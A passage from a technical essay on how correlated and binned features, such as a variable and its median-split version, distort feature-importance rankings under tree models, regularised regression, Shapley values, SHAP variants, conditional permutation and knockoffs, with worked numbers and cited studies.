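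The correction rescores the splits of a tree that already exists, so it does not settle how X and B share credit. If X scored slightly better than B at the first split, X keeps the credit, because new data confirm that the split is useful, even though splitting on B would have been almost as useful.

### Forests and boosting

Random forests usually consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so they can split on B when X is not in the subset. Suppose the data contain X, B and Z, and the forest considers two of them at a time. One of the three possible pairs leaves out X, and trees that draw that pair for the first split use B. If the forest chooses X whenever both X and B are available, B's importance averages 0.21 and X's averages 0.79. If the forest considers only one feature at a time, B comes up before X half the time, and the averages are 0.32 for B and 0.68 for X, the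 same as with even tie-breaking.

| How the trees choose between X and B | X | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always wins | 1.00 | 0 | 0.72 |
| B always wins | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ties broken evenly | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Forest considering two of the three features, X beating B | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Forest considering one feature at a time | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The size of the subset can therefore determine whether X or Z ranks first. Analysts choose this setting to improve accuracy and may not realise that it also affects the ranking.

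Gradient boosting trains each tree on the errors left by the trees before it. Suppose each tree makes a single split and the program applies only 10% of each correction, a common way to avoid fitting noise. X and B tie in the first tree. The remaining error is X minus a small step at the median, so the best split of X is now about 0.2 above or below the median. That split explains 0.524, while B, which can split only at the median, explains 0.516. The second tree therefore splits on X even if the first split on B. After that, B gets credit mainly from trees where X is unavailable, because many boosting set-ups randomly leave out some of the columns for each tree.

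Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that when correlated features are equally useful, the one chosen first gains a lasting advantage. They say its selection leaves errors that slightly favour choosing it again, so importance builds up on one arbitrary member of the group. Randomly leaving out columns weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The argument is not obviously right, because removing part of one feature's signal leaves the other's separate signal untouched, which should favour the other.

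Their experiments give it some support. Within a group of five equally important features, the top feature's share of the importance grew as they added trees to a single model. That share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

A second experiment is less convincing. Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average rank correlation between the rankings from repeated runs. When features within a group had a correlation of 0.9, a normally tuned model scored 0.958 and one very large model of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. They attribute the large model's lower score to its long sequence of trees. But the large model was almost as far behind when features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972), and its prediction error was also higher, so much of its instability may come from fitting noise.

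### Useless features that outrank real ones

Correlation can also make a useless feature rank above the ones that affect the outcome, even when all of them are continuous. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to the sum of two features plus noise. Three other features had no effect, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with both of the two that did. Those two had the highest impurity importance when their correlation with each other was also 0.8, but all three useless features outranked them when it was 0.5.

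This happens because each split in a tree is chosen using one feature at a time. When the two real features have a correlation of 0.5, each has a covariance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with the outcome. Each useless feature partly reflects both real ones, so its covariance with the outcome is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and it makes a better first split. Binning the two real features would probably widen the gap, since later splits could no longer use the variation inside their bins.

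Fröhlich and colleagues propose weighting people differently when the tree evaluates a split. For each candidate feature, a person's weight is the overall probability of their value divided by its probability given their other features. People with unusual combinations therefore get more weight, and the candidate feature becomes independent of the other features in the weighted data.

One of their examples has two yes-or-no features that agree for 80% of people, and an outcome that depends only on the first. The average outcome is 0.2 when the second feature is "no" and 0.8 when it is "yes", so the second looks useful. The method gives people whose features agree a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the rest a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. All four combinations then have equal total weight, and the average outcome is 0.5 whether the second feature is "no" or "yes", so splitting on it gains nothing.

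Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate it. In this example, the weighted data are only as informative as 64% of the original rows. Fröhlich and colleagues cap the weights to keep this percentage above a chosen minimum, which they set at 25% in their forest experiments.

The score measures how well importance separates real features from useless ones, and a score of 1 means that every real feature ranks above every useless one. In one difficult setting, with 100 features taking three values each and 5,000 rows, weighting raised the score from 0.417 to 0.999. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed. With 500 rows the score stayed at 0.417, and with continuous features and 5,000 rows it reached only 0.656.

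The method cannot separate X from B. It gives more weight to people with unusual combinations of the two, but X determines B, so nobody has a category that conflicts with their X. With a median split, the overall probability of a person's category is 0.5 and its probability given X is 1, so everyone gets the same weight and the tree chooses between X and B exactly as before.

### Penalised and unpenalised coefficients

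Linear regression can separate the effects of X and B because they are not exact copies. If Y rises in a straight line with X, ordinary least squares gives X a coefficient of 1 and B a coefficient of 0, given enough data. The correlation of 0.80 between X and B multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by about 1.66, so in a small sample B may get a sizeable coefficient by chance and X a correspondingly smaller one.

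Ridge regression gives B a positive coefficient even with unlimited data, because its penalty is lower for two moderate coefficients than for one large one. If λ is the weight of the penalty against the mean squared error, X and B are both standardised, and their correlation is r = 0.798, the solution is:

- coefficient of X = (1 + λ − r²) / ((1 + λ)² − r²)
- coefficient of B = λr / ((1 + λ)² − r²)

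Z is independent of both, so its coefficient simply shrinks to 0.85/(1 + λ).

The lasso keeps X and drops B. If it minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, X's coefficient is 1 − λ, which leaves λX unexplained. Another feature enters the model only if its covariance with this unexplained part exceeds λ, and B's covariance with it is only 0.80λ.

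| Method | X | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 |

With ridge regression, Z ranks above X for penalties between about 0.18 and 2.1. X ranks above Z again at higher penalties, because each coefficient then mostly reflects how well its feature predicts Y on its own. With the lasso, X ranks above Z at every penalty that leaves either in the model. But if the true effect is a step at the median, the lasso keeps B and drops X, so the result depends on which version has the more linear relationship with Y.

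### Why no ranking can satisfy models that disagree

The two trees at the start of this section predict equally well but rank X and B in opposite orders. The same three researchers who studied boosting, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such disagreement rules out a ranking with three desirable properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the higher score.
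- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties.

Suppose one model scores feature J above feature K, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say J above K. Because the ranking is stable, J also ranks above K for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put K above J, a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts K above J.

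The computer proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, which assumes only that the models disagree. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often they disagree.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 XGBoost models that differed only in the random seed, which determined the rows and columns sampled for each tree. They compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68%. This share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones.

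A dataset is counted if it has just one unstable pair, even though both features may be near the bottom of the ranking, where their order hardly matters. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a pair with a true rate of 10% would be detected with 20 models only 32% of the time. (Elsewhere they give the detection rate as 60%, which fits a true rate of 15%.) But a pair with a true rate of 5% would also be counted 7.5% of the time. With hundreds of pairs such errors add up, so the survey could overstate the problem as well as understate it.

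In the breast-cancer example, two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair has a correlation of 0.82 but unequal importance, and its order flipped in only 2% of comparisons. Testing every model on the same patients, instead of different patients for each model, reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

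In a simulation of loan applications with five related income features, the main reason for rejection differed between retrained models for 43% of rejected applicants.

### Which results rest on assumptions

The theorem needs no assumption about how a model learns, but the claim that disagreement is unavoidable assumes that the features are interchangeable, that the training procedure treats them alike, and that training involves some randomness. Each order is then equally likely. When Caraker and colleagues turned off all random sampling of rows and columns, 50 XGBoost models trained on the same data gave identical rankings.

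They also derive how unequally different kinds of model treat interchangeable features, using the ratio of the favoured feature's score to another's:

| Model | Predicted ratio at correlation ρ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Assumed numbers of splits |
| Lasso | Infinite | Assumes that the lasso keeps one feature per group |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | Informal argument |
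| Neural network | No general formula | Depends on the network |

The boosting formula predicts a ratio of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but in simulations the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Multiplying ρ² by about 0.6, close to the 0.64 that a median split keeps, improves the fit for single-split trees. The formula also assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits, which is only roughly true, and less so in deeper trees. Caraker and colleagues describe such figures as order-of-magnitude predictions, and they did not test the lasso and forest results on data.

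A lasso doesn't always drop one of two correlated features. If two features have a correlation of 0.5 and each have a true coefficient of 1, a lasso with a penalty of 0.3 keeps both, with coefficients of 0.8. It drops one only when that feature improves the fit too little to offset its penalty, as happens to the binned version B when X is also in the model.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training the model many times with different seeds and averaging the importance scores. Interchangeable features then converge to the same score, and the analyst reports a tie. This gives up completeness for stability but doesn't change the model used for predictions. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of flips within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

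Pairs with similar but unequal importance need more models for a stable ranking. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, the flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. It was zero with 50, probably because there were only 50 models to draw from. Under the paper's formula, it would take about 120 models to bring this pair's rate down to 5%.

The averaging can be simple. In their boosting paper, Caraker and colleagues compared plain averaging over seeds with a longer procedure that varies the model settings and selects models that rely on different features. Both scored about 0.977 for stability in simulations with a correlation of 0.9. On the breast-cancer data, the longer procedure scored 0.925 and plain averaging 0.862, both far above the 0.376 of a single tuned model.

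X and B are not interchangeable, so only part of this theory applies to them. The theorem applies whenever retrained models rank them in different orders, as the trees with random tie-breaking do. It doesn't apply to the lasso, which always keeps X when the effect is linear. The coin-toss result doesn't apply, because swapping X and B would make the predictions worse.

Correlated features with clearly different effects often keep a stable order. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age matters about three times as much and their order never flipped. Caraker and colleagues also simulated two correlated features and varied the difference between their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.8, close to that of X and B, flips disappeared once the coefficients differed by 0.5. Their results conflict at a correlation of 0.9, where a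 difference of 0.2 gave a flip rate of 48% in one set of simulations and zero in another. The coefficients of X and B differ by 1 in the running example, which suggests a stable order in boosted models, though neither feature in these simulations was a binned version of the other.

With random tie-breaking, averaging over many trees brings X's score to 0.68 and B's to 0.32, while Z's stays at 0.72. The resulting ranking is stable and has no ties, but it places X above B even though B won in half of the trees. It also places Z first every time, although X explains more of the outcome and ranks first in half of the individual trees.

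## Shapley values and SHAP with a variable and its binned version

The averages of 0.68 for X and 0.32 for B are Shapley values because breaking ties at random amounts to putting X and B in a random order, and a Shapley value averages over all orders.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply the rule to explained variance. Let v(S) be the variance explained by the best possible prediction from a set S of features. With d features in total, the score of feature j is

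φⱼ = (1/d) × the sum, over every set S without j, of [v(S and j) − v(S)] / (number of sets of that size without j)

The term in brackets is what j adds to the features already in S. Each size of S has the same total weight, 1/d, split equally among the sets of that size. This gives the same result as averaging what j adds when it enters, over all possible orders of the features.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

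- Efficiency: the scores add up to what all the features explain together.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two separate totals, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

None of these axioms requires a redundant feature to score zero. B adds nothing to a set that contains X, but it adds 0.64 to the empty set, so the dummy axiom does not apply to it.

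Impossible rows are not a problem here, because v(S) depends only on averages over people who can exist. Owen and Prieur count this as an advantage over an older way of dividing variance, which can produce negative scores and fails when some combinations of values cannot occur. The disadvantage is that an exact calculation requires v for every set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets.

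### How X and B divide the credit

Z is independent of X and B and has its own term in the formula for Y, so the variance explained by any set of variables is the sum of a part from X and B and a part from Z. Shapley values are additive, so we can score the two parts separately. Z's Shapley value is 0.72, and the values for X and B sum to the other 1.00.

With two features there are only two orders. The first feature either enters alone and adds v(1), or enters second and adds whatever the other one left unexplained. Owen and Prieur's formula is the average of the two:

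φ₁ = ½ [v(1 and 2) + v(1) − v(2)]

X explains 1.00 alone and also 1.00 together with B. If B alone explains a share s, then

- score of X = ½ (1 + 1 − s) = 1 − s/2
- score of B = ½ (1 + s − 1) = s/2

Half of the share that binning keeps therefore goes to the binned version, and X gets the rest.

| Version added beside X | Share it keeps | Score of X | Score of the added version | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
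| None | – | 1.00 | – | 0.72 |
| 90/10 split | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 80/20 split | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Median split | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Three equal groups | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Quartiles | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

X drops below Z once the binned version keeps more than about 55% of X's effect, so good bins lower X's rank more than bad ones. An analyst who replaces a crude 80/20 split with quartiles will see X fall from first place to second, although X, Z and the outcome have not changed.

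The scores of X and B still add up to 1.00, so a reader who knows the two columns belong together can add them to get the right total. X also never scores below B, because it adds at least as much as B to every set. Dropping the lower-scoring column of the pair is therefore safe, which is not true of permutation importance.

Adding more binned versions of X lowers its score further. With both the median split and the quartiles included, X scores 0.46, the quartiles 0.32 and the median split 0.21. All three share the credit for what the median split explains. X and the quartiles share the credit for what the quartiles explain beyond the median split, and X gets the rest.

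The split also depends on the kind of prediction used to compute v. If the effect is a step at the median, X and B each give the best possible prediction alone, so each scores 0.50. Many analysts instead compute v from linear regressions, a version that Owen and Prieur trace to a 1980 book by Lindeman and colleagues. A straight line in X explains only 0.64 of the step, while B explains all of it, so B scores 0.68 and X scores 0.32.

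### Relabelling changes nothing, but binning does

Owen and Prieur prove that one-to-one transformations leave every score unchanged. Switching height from centimetres to inches, replacing bilirubin with its logarithm, or coding B as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 leaves v the same for every set. In their most extreme example, the function is 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is always a million times x₂. The two features score the same, even though x₁ looks far more important from its coefficient and variance. This is because each feature determines the other, so the function can be written in terms of either one alone.

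Binning is not one-to-one, so the theorem does not cover it, and v(B) falls to 0.64.

Splitting a categorical variable into several yes-or-no columns isn't covered either, because it changes the number of features. Suppose the software replaces B with two columns, "above the median" and "below the median". The two columns hold the same information with the codes reversed. X's score drops from 0.68 to 0.58, and the two columns get 0.21 each, for a total of 0.42 compared with B's original 0.32. The extra column adds no information, but it raises the chance that some version of B enters before X.

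### A test with three binned copies of one target

*The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) uses the same Shapley rule with a different v. Here v(S) is the average amount by which learning the features in S shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes, divided by the largest possible shift. It is 0 if the features carry no information about the outcome and 1 if they determine it.

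One of their test datasets has three features, all made by cutting the target itself into ranges. They have 10, 50 and 1,000 levels, and the third determines the target completely, which makes the other two redundant. The scores are 0.297, 0.342 and 0.361, so a reader might mistake all three for moderately useful predictors. The scores are close because, on this measure, the 10-level feature alone captures about 0.9 of the information.

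With five versions instead of three, the scores range from 0.179 for 10 levels to 0.216 for 1,000. Pries and colleagues also tried adding an exact copy of the 1,000-level column to the original three. The 1,000-level column's score fell from 0.361 to 0.262, and the 10-level column's fell from 0.297 to 0.223. Together the two copies scored 0.524, compared with 0.361 for the single column, so duplicating the column moved credit to it from the coarser versions.

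Pries and colleagues also prove that replacing a feature with any function of itself never raises its score, and they conclude that a binned variable scores no higher with fewer bins. That is guaranteed only if the coarser bins are made by merging the finer ones. For example, if the effect is a step at the median, splitting the variable into two equal groups explains all of it, but splitting it into three explains only two thirds because the middle group contains values from both sides of the step.

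They then checked whether other importance scores follow the same pattern on these datasets. Of 468 methods, 241 passed, 98 gave a clearly higher score to a version with fewer bins, and 129 crashed or ran too long. This was one of 18 tests. Their own method passed all of them, and no other method passed more than 11. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because they built the tests from properties they had already proved for their method.

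### Marginal and conditional SHAP

SHAP applies the Shapley rule to one person's prediction. Its v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S are fixed at that person's values and the other features vary. Marginal SHAP draws the other features from the whole population, regardless of the fixed values. Conditional SHAP draws them from people who match the fixed values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree when the features are independent. They can differ here because X completely determines B.

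Suppose the model is X + 0.85Z and a person has X = 2.5. Z contributes 0.85Z under both versions of SHAP, so we can leave it out. Under marginal SHAP, knowing B changes nothing because the model doesn't use it, so X gets 2.50 and B gets 0.

Under conditional SHAP, knowing that this person is above the median raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.80, which is the average of X in the upper half. B adds 0.80 if it enters first and nothing if it enters after X, so its score is the average of the two, 0.40. X gets the other 2.10.

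Someone with X = 0.1 also gets 0.40 for B, which leaves −0.30 for X. The score for X is negative because 0.1 is well below 0.80, the expected X of someone known to be in the upper half. Readers of SHAP charts usually take a negative bar to mean that a value lowers the prediction compared with an average person. That would be wrong here, because this person's X is above average and the model's prediction rises with X.

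The second model from the earlier sections makes the same predictions but moves 0.80 times the sign of X from the X term to the category. These are the average absolute SHAP values for both:

| | X | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, first model | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Marginal, second model | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Marginal SHAP ranks X first in one model and last in the other. Conditional SHAP gives the same values for both models, because it uses only rows that can occur, and it ranks X second in both. The conditional averages for X and B add up to 0.92 rather than 0.80, because taking absolute values makes the negative scores of people near the median positive. Adding the two bars in a SHAP chart therefore does not reliably give the combined importance of a variable and its binned version.

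### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only marginal SHAP describes the model. Their simplest example has two yes-or-no features that always agree, coded 0 and 1, and a model that returns the first. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature ¼, while marginal SHAP gives the first ½ and the second 0.

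Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument in which the model's inputs are the causes and its output is the effect. They distinguish a person's true age from the number typed into the age field. The typed number causes the output, whatever age causes in the world, so measuring an input's effect means changing that input and leaving the others alone. The absent inputs then keep their usual distribution, which is how marginal SHAP fills them in. Janzing and colleagues draw all the absent inputs together, so X and its binned version B can contradict each other only when one is known and the other is absent.

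This is a convincing account of the model for an ordinary pair of correlated features. It also makes sense for X and B, since age and age group are separate fields and someone can mistype one of them. But in that case it describes the effect of a data-entry error, which few readers of a medical paper are asking about.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite view. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they extend a common SHAP algorithm to dependent features. In their examples, the extended algorithm comes closer than the original to the true Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional values. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Janzing and colleagues object to using conditional values as the target, however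 accurately they are approximated.

Conditional SHAP also requires modeling how the features depend on one another, and the usual methods have difficulty with a binned pair. One method treats the features as jointly normal. For the person with X = 2.5, the expected value of S is then 2.0, even though S, the category code, can only be −1 or 1. The second model's expected prediction with X known and S absent would be 3.3 instead of the correct 2.5. An analyst who knows that B comes from X can avoid the error by computing the category instead of estimating it, but general-purpose software doesn't have this information.

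How much credit conditional SHAP gives an unused feature depends on how strongly it is correlated with a used one. Owen and Prieur show that if a model returns x₁ and ignores a normally distributed x₂ with correlation ρ, the unused feature gets ρ²/2 of the variance. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, simulated such a case with a correlation of 0.8 and the model 2x₁ + x₃. These are the exact global scores, based on explained variance:

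| Feature | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, used | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| x₂, unused but correlated with x₁ | 1.28 | 0 |
| x₃, used and independent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 60 samples of 500 rows, x₂ was significant every time with the conditional method and 5% of the time with the marginal method, the rate expected by chance. A median split happens to have almost the same correlation with its original variable, 0.798. The conditional scores are 0.68 and 0.32 as shares of 4.00, the same as for X and B.

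Gnasso considers both versions defensible answers to different questions. He found that his 95% confidence intervals for the two correlated features contained the true scores only 77% and 70% of the time. When the correlation is about 0.9 or more, he recommends one score for the whole group. His theory assumes that the features have a joint density, so it doesn't cover a variable and its binned version.

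### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) favour marginal SHAP for explaining a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the world.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP with US health-survey records on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal SHAP assigned no credit to body-mass index because the model did not use it. Conditional SHAP assigned it some credit and lowered the relative importance of the other features. They consider this useful for checking for bias, since a model can rely indirectly on a protected feature that its developers left out.

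For the first purpose, they used Lending Club data and a logistic regression that predicted default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. No other ranking could have lowered it faster, because on the scale where logistic regression adds up its terms, a marginal SHAP value is exactly the drop in risk from setting that feature to its average. The exercise assumes that an applicant can change one feature at a time. An applicant who pays off a loan changes the amount of debt and the debt band together, so separate scores for the two are of little help.

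The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, which may keep the wrong gene from a correlated group. Ranking by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal SHAP at every point in the list, because conditional SHAP gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. When they applied marginal SHAP to an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's, the model itself spread credit among correlated genes.

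Spreading credit across a group of genes makes sense when nobody knows which one matters and a laboratory can test several. But the analyst made B from X, so there is nothing to find out, and spreading credit between them only pushes X below Z in the ranking. Conditional SHAP is therefore good for identifying which columns carry information but bad for measuring how much age matters.

### Objections to both versions

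Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both as general measures of importance. Against the conditional version, they show that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of the others. Their proof concerns single predictions, but the same weights apply to explained variance. Suppose Y is the sum of two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each explains 2.25 alone and the two explain 3.00 together, so each scores 1.50. After the analyst adds a copy of the second, the first drops to 1.25 and the two copies total 1.75. Two audits of what is in effect the same model can therefore disagree about a protected feature, only because one of them counted a duplicate column. (Z escaped this in the running example because it is independent of X.)

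Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection about impossible rows to the marginal version that Hooker and colleagues raised to permutation importance. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two features and a third column that holds their product. They also cite work in which Slack and others built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on SHAP's artificial rows, so the explanations look fair. A binned column would make this deception easy, because any row whose category contradicts its X must be artificial.

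Some of their objections apply even when features are independent. For example, if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value.

Frye and others proposed a fix that gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. This is a fair complaint for correlated medical measurements, but for a binned pair the analyst has all the knowledge required. If X always enters before B, X scores 1.00, B scores 0 and Z keeps 0.72, the same as if B had never been in the data. The drawback is that a model that does use B, like the second one above, appears not to.

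### What common software computes

According to SHAP's current documentation, the default method for tree models depends on whether the analyst supplies a background dataset. If the analyst does, the program computes marginal SHAP, which it calls "interventional". Otherwise it uses a third method, called path-dependent. This default dates from version 0.47, released in March 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees by default. For other models, many analysts use KernelSHAP. Kumar and colleagues point out that its definition is conditional but that its algorithm approximates the marginal version.

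The path-dependent method follows the tree from the top. At a split on a known feature it takes the person's branch, and at a split on an absent one it takes both and weights them by the number of training rows in each. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but it can differ from conditional SHAP a good deal. The large trees on X and B alone, from the previous section, show this for the person with X = 2.5:

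| Method | Tree that uses only X | Tree that splits on B first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | X 2.50, B 0 | X 1.48, B 1.02 |
| Marginal | X 2.50, B 0 | X 1.68, B 0.82 |
| Conditional | X 2.10, B 0.40 | X 2.10, B 0.40 |

In the second tree, when X is known and B is absent, the path-dependent method gives the branch for the lower half a weight of one half, even though X = 2.5 rules out that branch. So this method also uses impossible combinations of X and B, and it gives B even more credit than marginal SHAP does.

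Neither of the program's defaults gives B any credit if the trees never split on it. A zero bar for B in an ordinary SHAP chart therefore means that the model ignored the category, which could still predict well alone. A positive bar means that the trees used B, but its height depends on whether the analyst supplied background data, and the chart doesn't show whether they did. Analysts who want conditional values need other software, such as the shapr package, which Gnasso lists as offering several ways to estimate them.

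## Scores for unique contributions and for groups of related features

A feature's unique contribution is only what it adds once all the other features are known. Unlike a Shapley value, it gives B no credit for information that X already supplies. One way to measure it is to refit the model without the feature. In the running example, this gives scores of 0.36 for X, 0 for B and 0.72 for Z.

X therefore ranks below Z, although it explains more of the outcome. The scores add up to only about 1.1 because neither X's score nor B's includes the 0.64 that they share. If B were an exact copy of X, either could replace the other, so both would score 0 and only Z would have any importance.

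A unique contribution of zero can still be useful. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) recommends the unique contribution for deciding whether to collect a further measurement. For example, a clinic that already records age gains no information by also recording age group.

### Shuffling only among similar people

Refitting requires a new model for every feature. Conditional permutation keeps the original model and shuffles a feature's values only among people who match on the other features. Shuffling X this way gives someone above the median the X of another person above the median. The error rises by 0.73, twice the variance of X on each side of the median. Dividing the increase by two gives 0.36, the same as the refitting score.

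Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree in this way for squared error and the best possible predictor. The doubling comes from replacing each value with a single random draw. If the analyst averages the predictions over n draws before measuring the error, the error rises by (1 + 1/n) times the unique contribution. With real models the two methods can differ, because the score from refitting also depends on how removing a feature affects training.

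Shuffling B among people with the same X changes nothing, because they all have the same B. This holds even for the second function from the earlier sections, which uses B heavily and gives it an ordinary permutation score of 1.27. Conditional permutation gives both functions the same scores because it uses only rows that can occur.

Exact matches on a continuous X are rare, so software has to match people approximately. Strobl and others, who proposed the method for random forests in 2008, divided the related features at the trees' own split points and shuffled within the resulting cells. Approximate matching can give B some importance again. If the cells are fifths of X, the middle fifth contains people from both sides of the median, and shuffling gives half of them the wrong category. B scores 0.25 in the second function as a result. If the cells are quarters, B scores exactly 0, because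 one boundary falls on the median. Matching on many features requires wide cells, which Zhu and Apley warn can bring back substantial extrapolation.

In *MCIR*, Sengupta and colleagues compare a feature only with the few features most closely related to it. They divide the information that the feature adds to this group by the information that the feature and the group together carry about the model's output. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 for an exactly redundant feature such as B. Because the score is a proportion, a weak feature with no closely related features could outscore a strong one with several. The method showed its clearest advantage in tests where the researchers had added near-duplicate columns, and its results on real data were mixed.

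### How correlation lowers the scores

In a linear model with two standardised, normally distributed features, a feature with coefficient β has a unique contribution of β²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. If the correlation is 0.9, a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores 0.19. An uncorrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.25, so it ranks higher. Zhu and Apley consider this as serious a problem as extrapolation.

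In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) measured how a similar score affects rankings. Their score replaces a feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic column that keeps the feature's correlations with the others but is generated without the outcome. They reused the ten-feature simulation of Hooker and colleagues, varied the correlation between the first two features, and generated 1,000 datasets for each setting.

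When the two correlated features had the same weight as an uncorrelated third, permutation importance in a random forest ranked them too high as the correlation rose. The knockoff score, used with a linear model, ranked them correctly at correlations below 0.5 and too low at 0.5 or more. In another test, where one of the two had no effect, permutation importance ranked that feature too high at correlations of 0.5 or more. The knockoff score ranked it correctly but ranked the other correlated feature, which did have an effect, too low.

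Liang and colleagues prove why the change comes at 0.5. A knockoff must keep the original feature's correlation with its partner, ρ, and ideally it is also uncorrelated with the original. When ρ is above 0.5, it cannot do both, and its correlation with the original becomes 2ρ − 1. At a ρ of 0.9, that correlation is 0.8, so substituting the knockoff changes the predictions only a little.

They count the lower rankings as a failure because they judge them against the coefficients. As a measure of unique contribution, the score does better at high correlations than at moderate ones. For a feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1, substituting the knockoff raises the error by 4(1 − ρ) once ρ exceeds 0.5. At 0.9 this gives 0.40, close to the 0.38 from exact conditional permutation. At 0.5 the two figures are 2.00 and 1.50. (The only valid knockoff of B is B itself, because no other column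 has the same relation to X, so B scores 0.)

In 2025, Zhu and Apley proposed a score designed to avoid both the low scores and the extrapolation. Their method divides a feature's range into narrow intervals. For each person, it moves the feature from the lower to the upper end of the interval that contains their value, keeps their other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. Adding these changes across the intervals gives curves of the feature's effect, and the score is the variance of these curves. In an additive model, the score equals the variance of the feature's own term, however strongly the features are correlated.

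In one test, they trained a neural network on each of 100 datasets of 200 rows, in which two nearly identical features contributed about equally to the outcome. The two features' scores differed by 0.05 on average with the new method and by 0.13 with SHAP. In SHAP's worst case, one feature scored 0.689 and the other 0.005.

Another test used 10,000 rows and two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which interacted with a further feature. Zhu and Apley expected the interacting feature to rank higher. Their method ranked it higher in a neural network, a boosted-tree model and a random forest, which predicted about equally well. SHAP ranked it lower in both tree-based models, and permutation importance ranked it lower in the random forest. The comparison favours their method because they defined the right answer as the variance of each feature's terms, which their score is designed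 to measure.

Changing a feature in small steps does not help with B, because any change to B contradicts the person's X. The method therefore gives X a score of 1.00 and B a score of 0 in the first function, and X 0.36 and B 0.64 in the second.

### Better models and unique contributions

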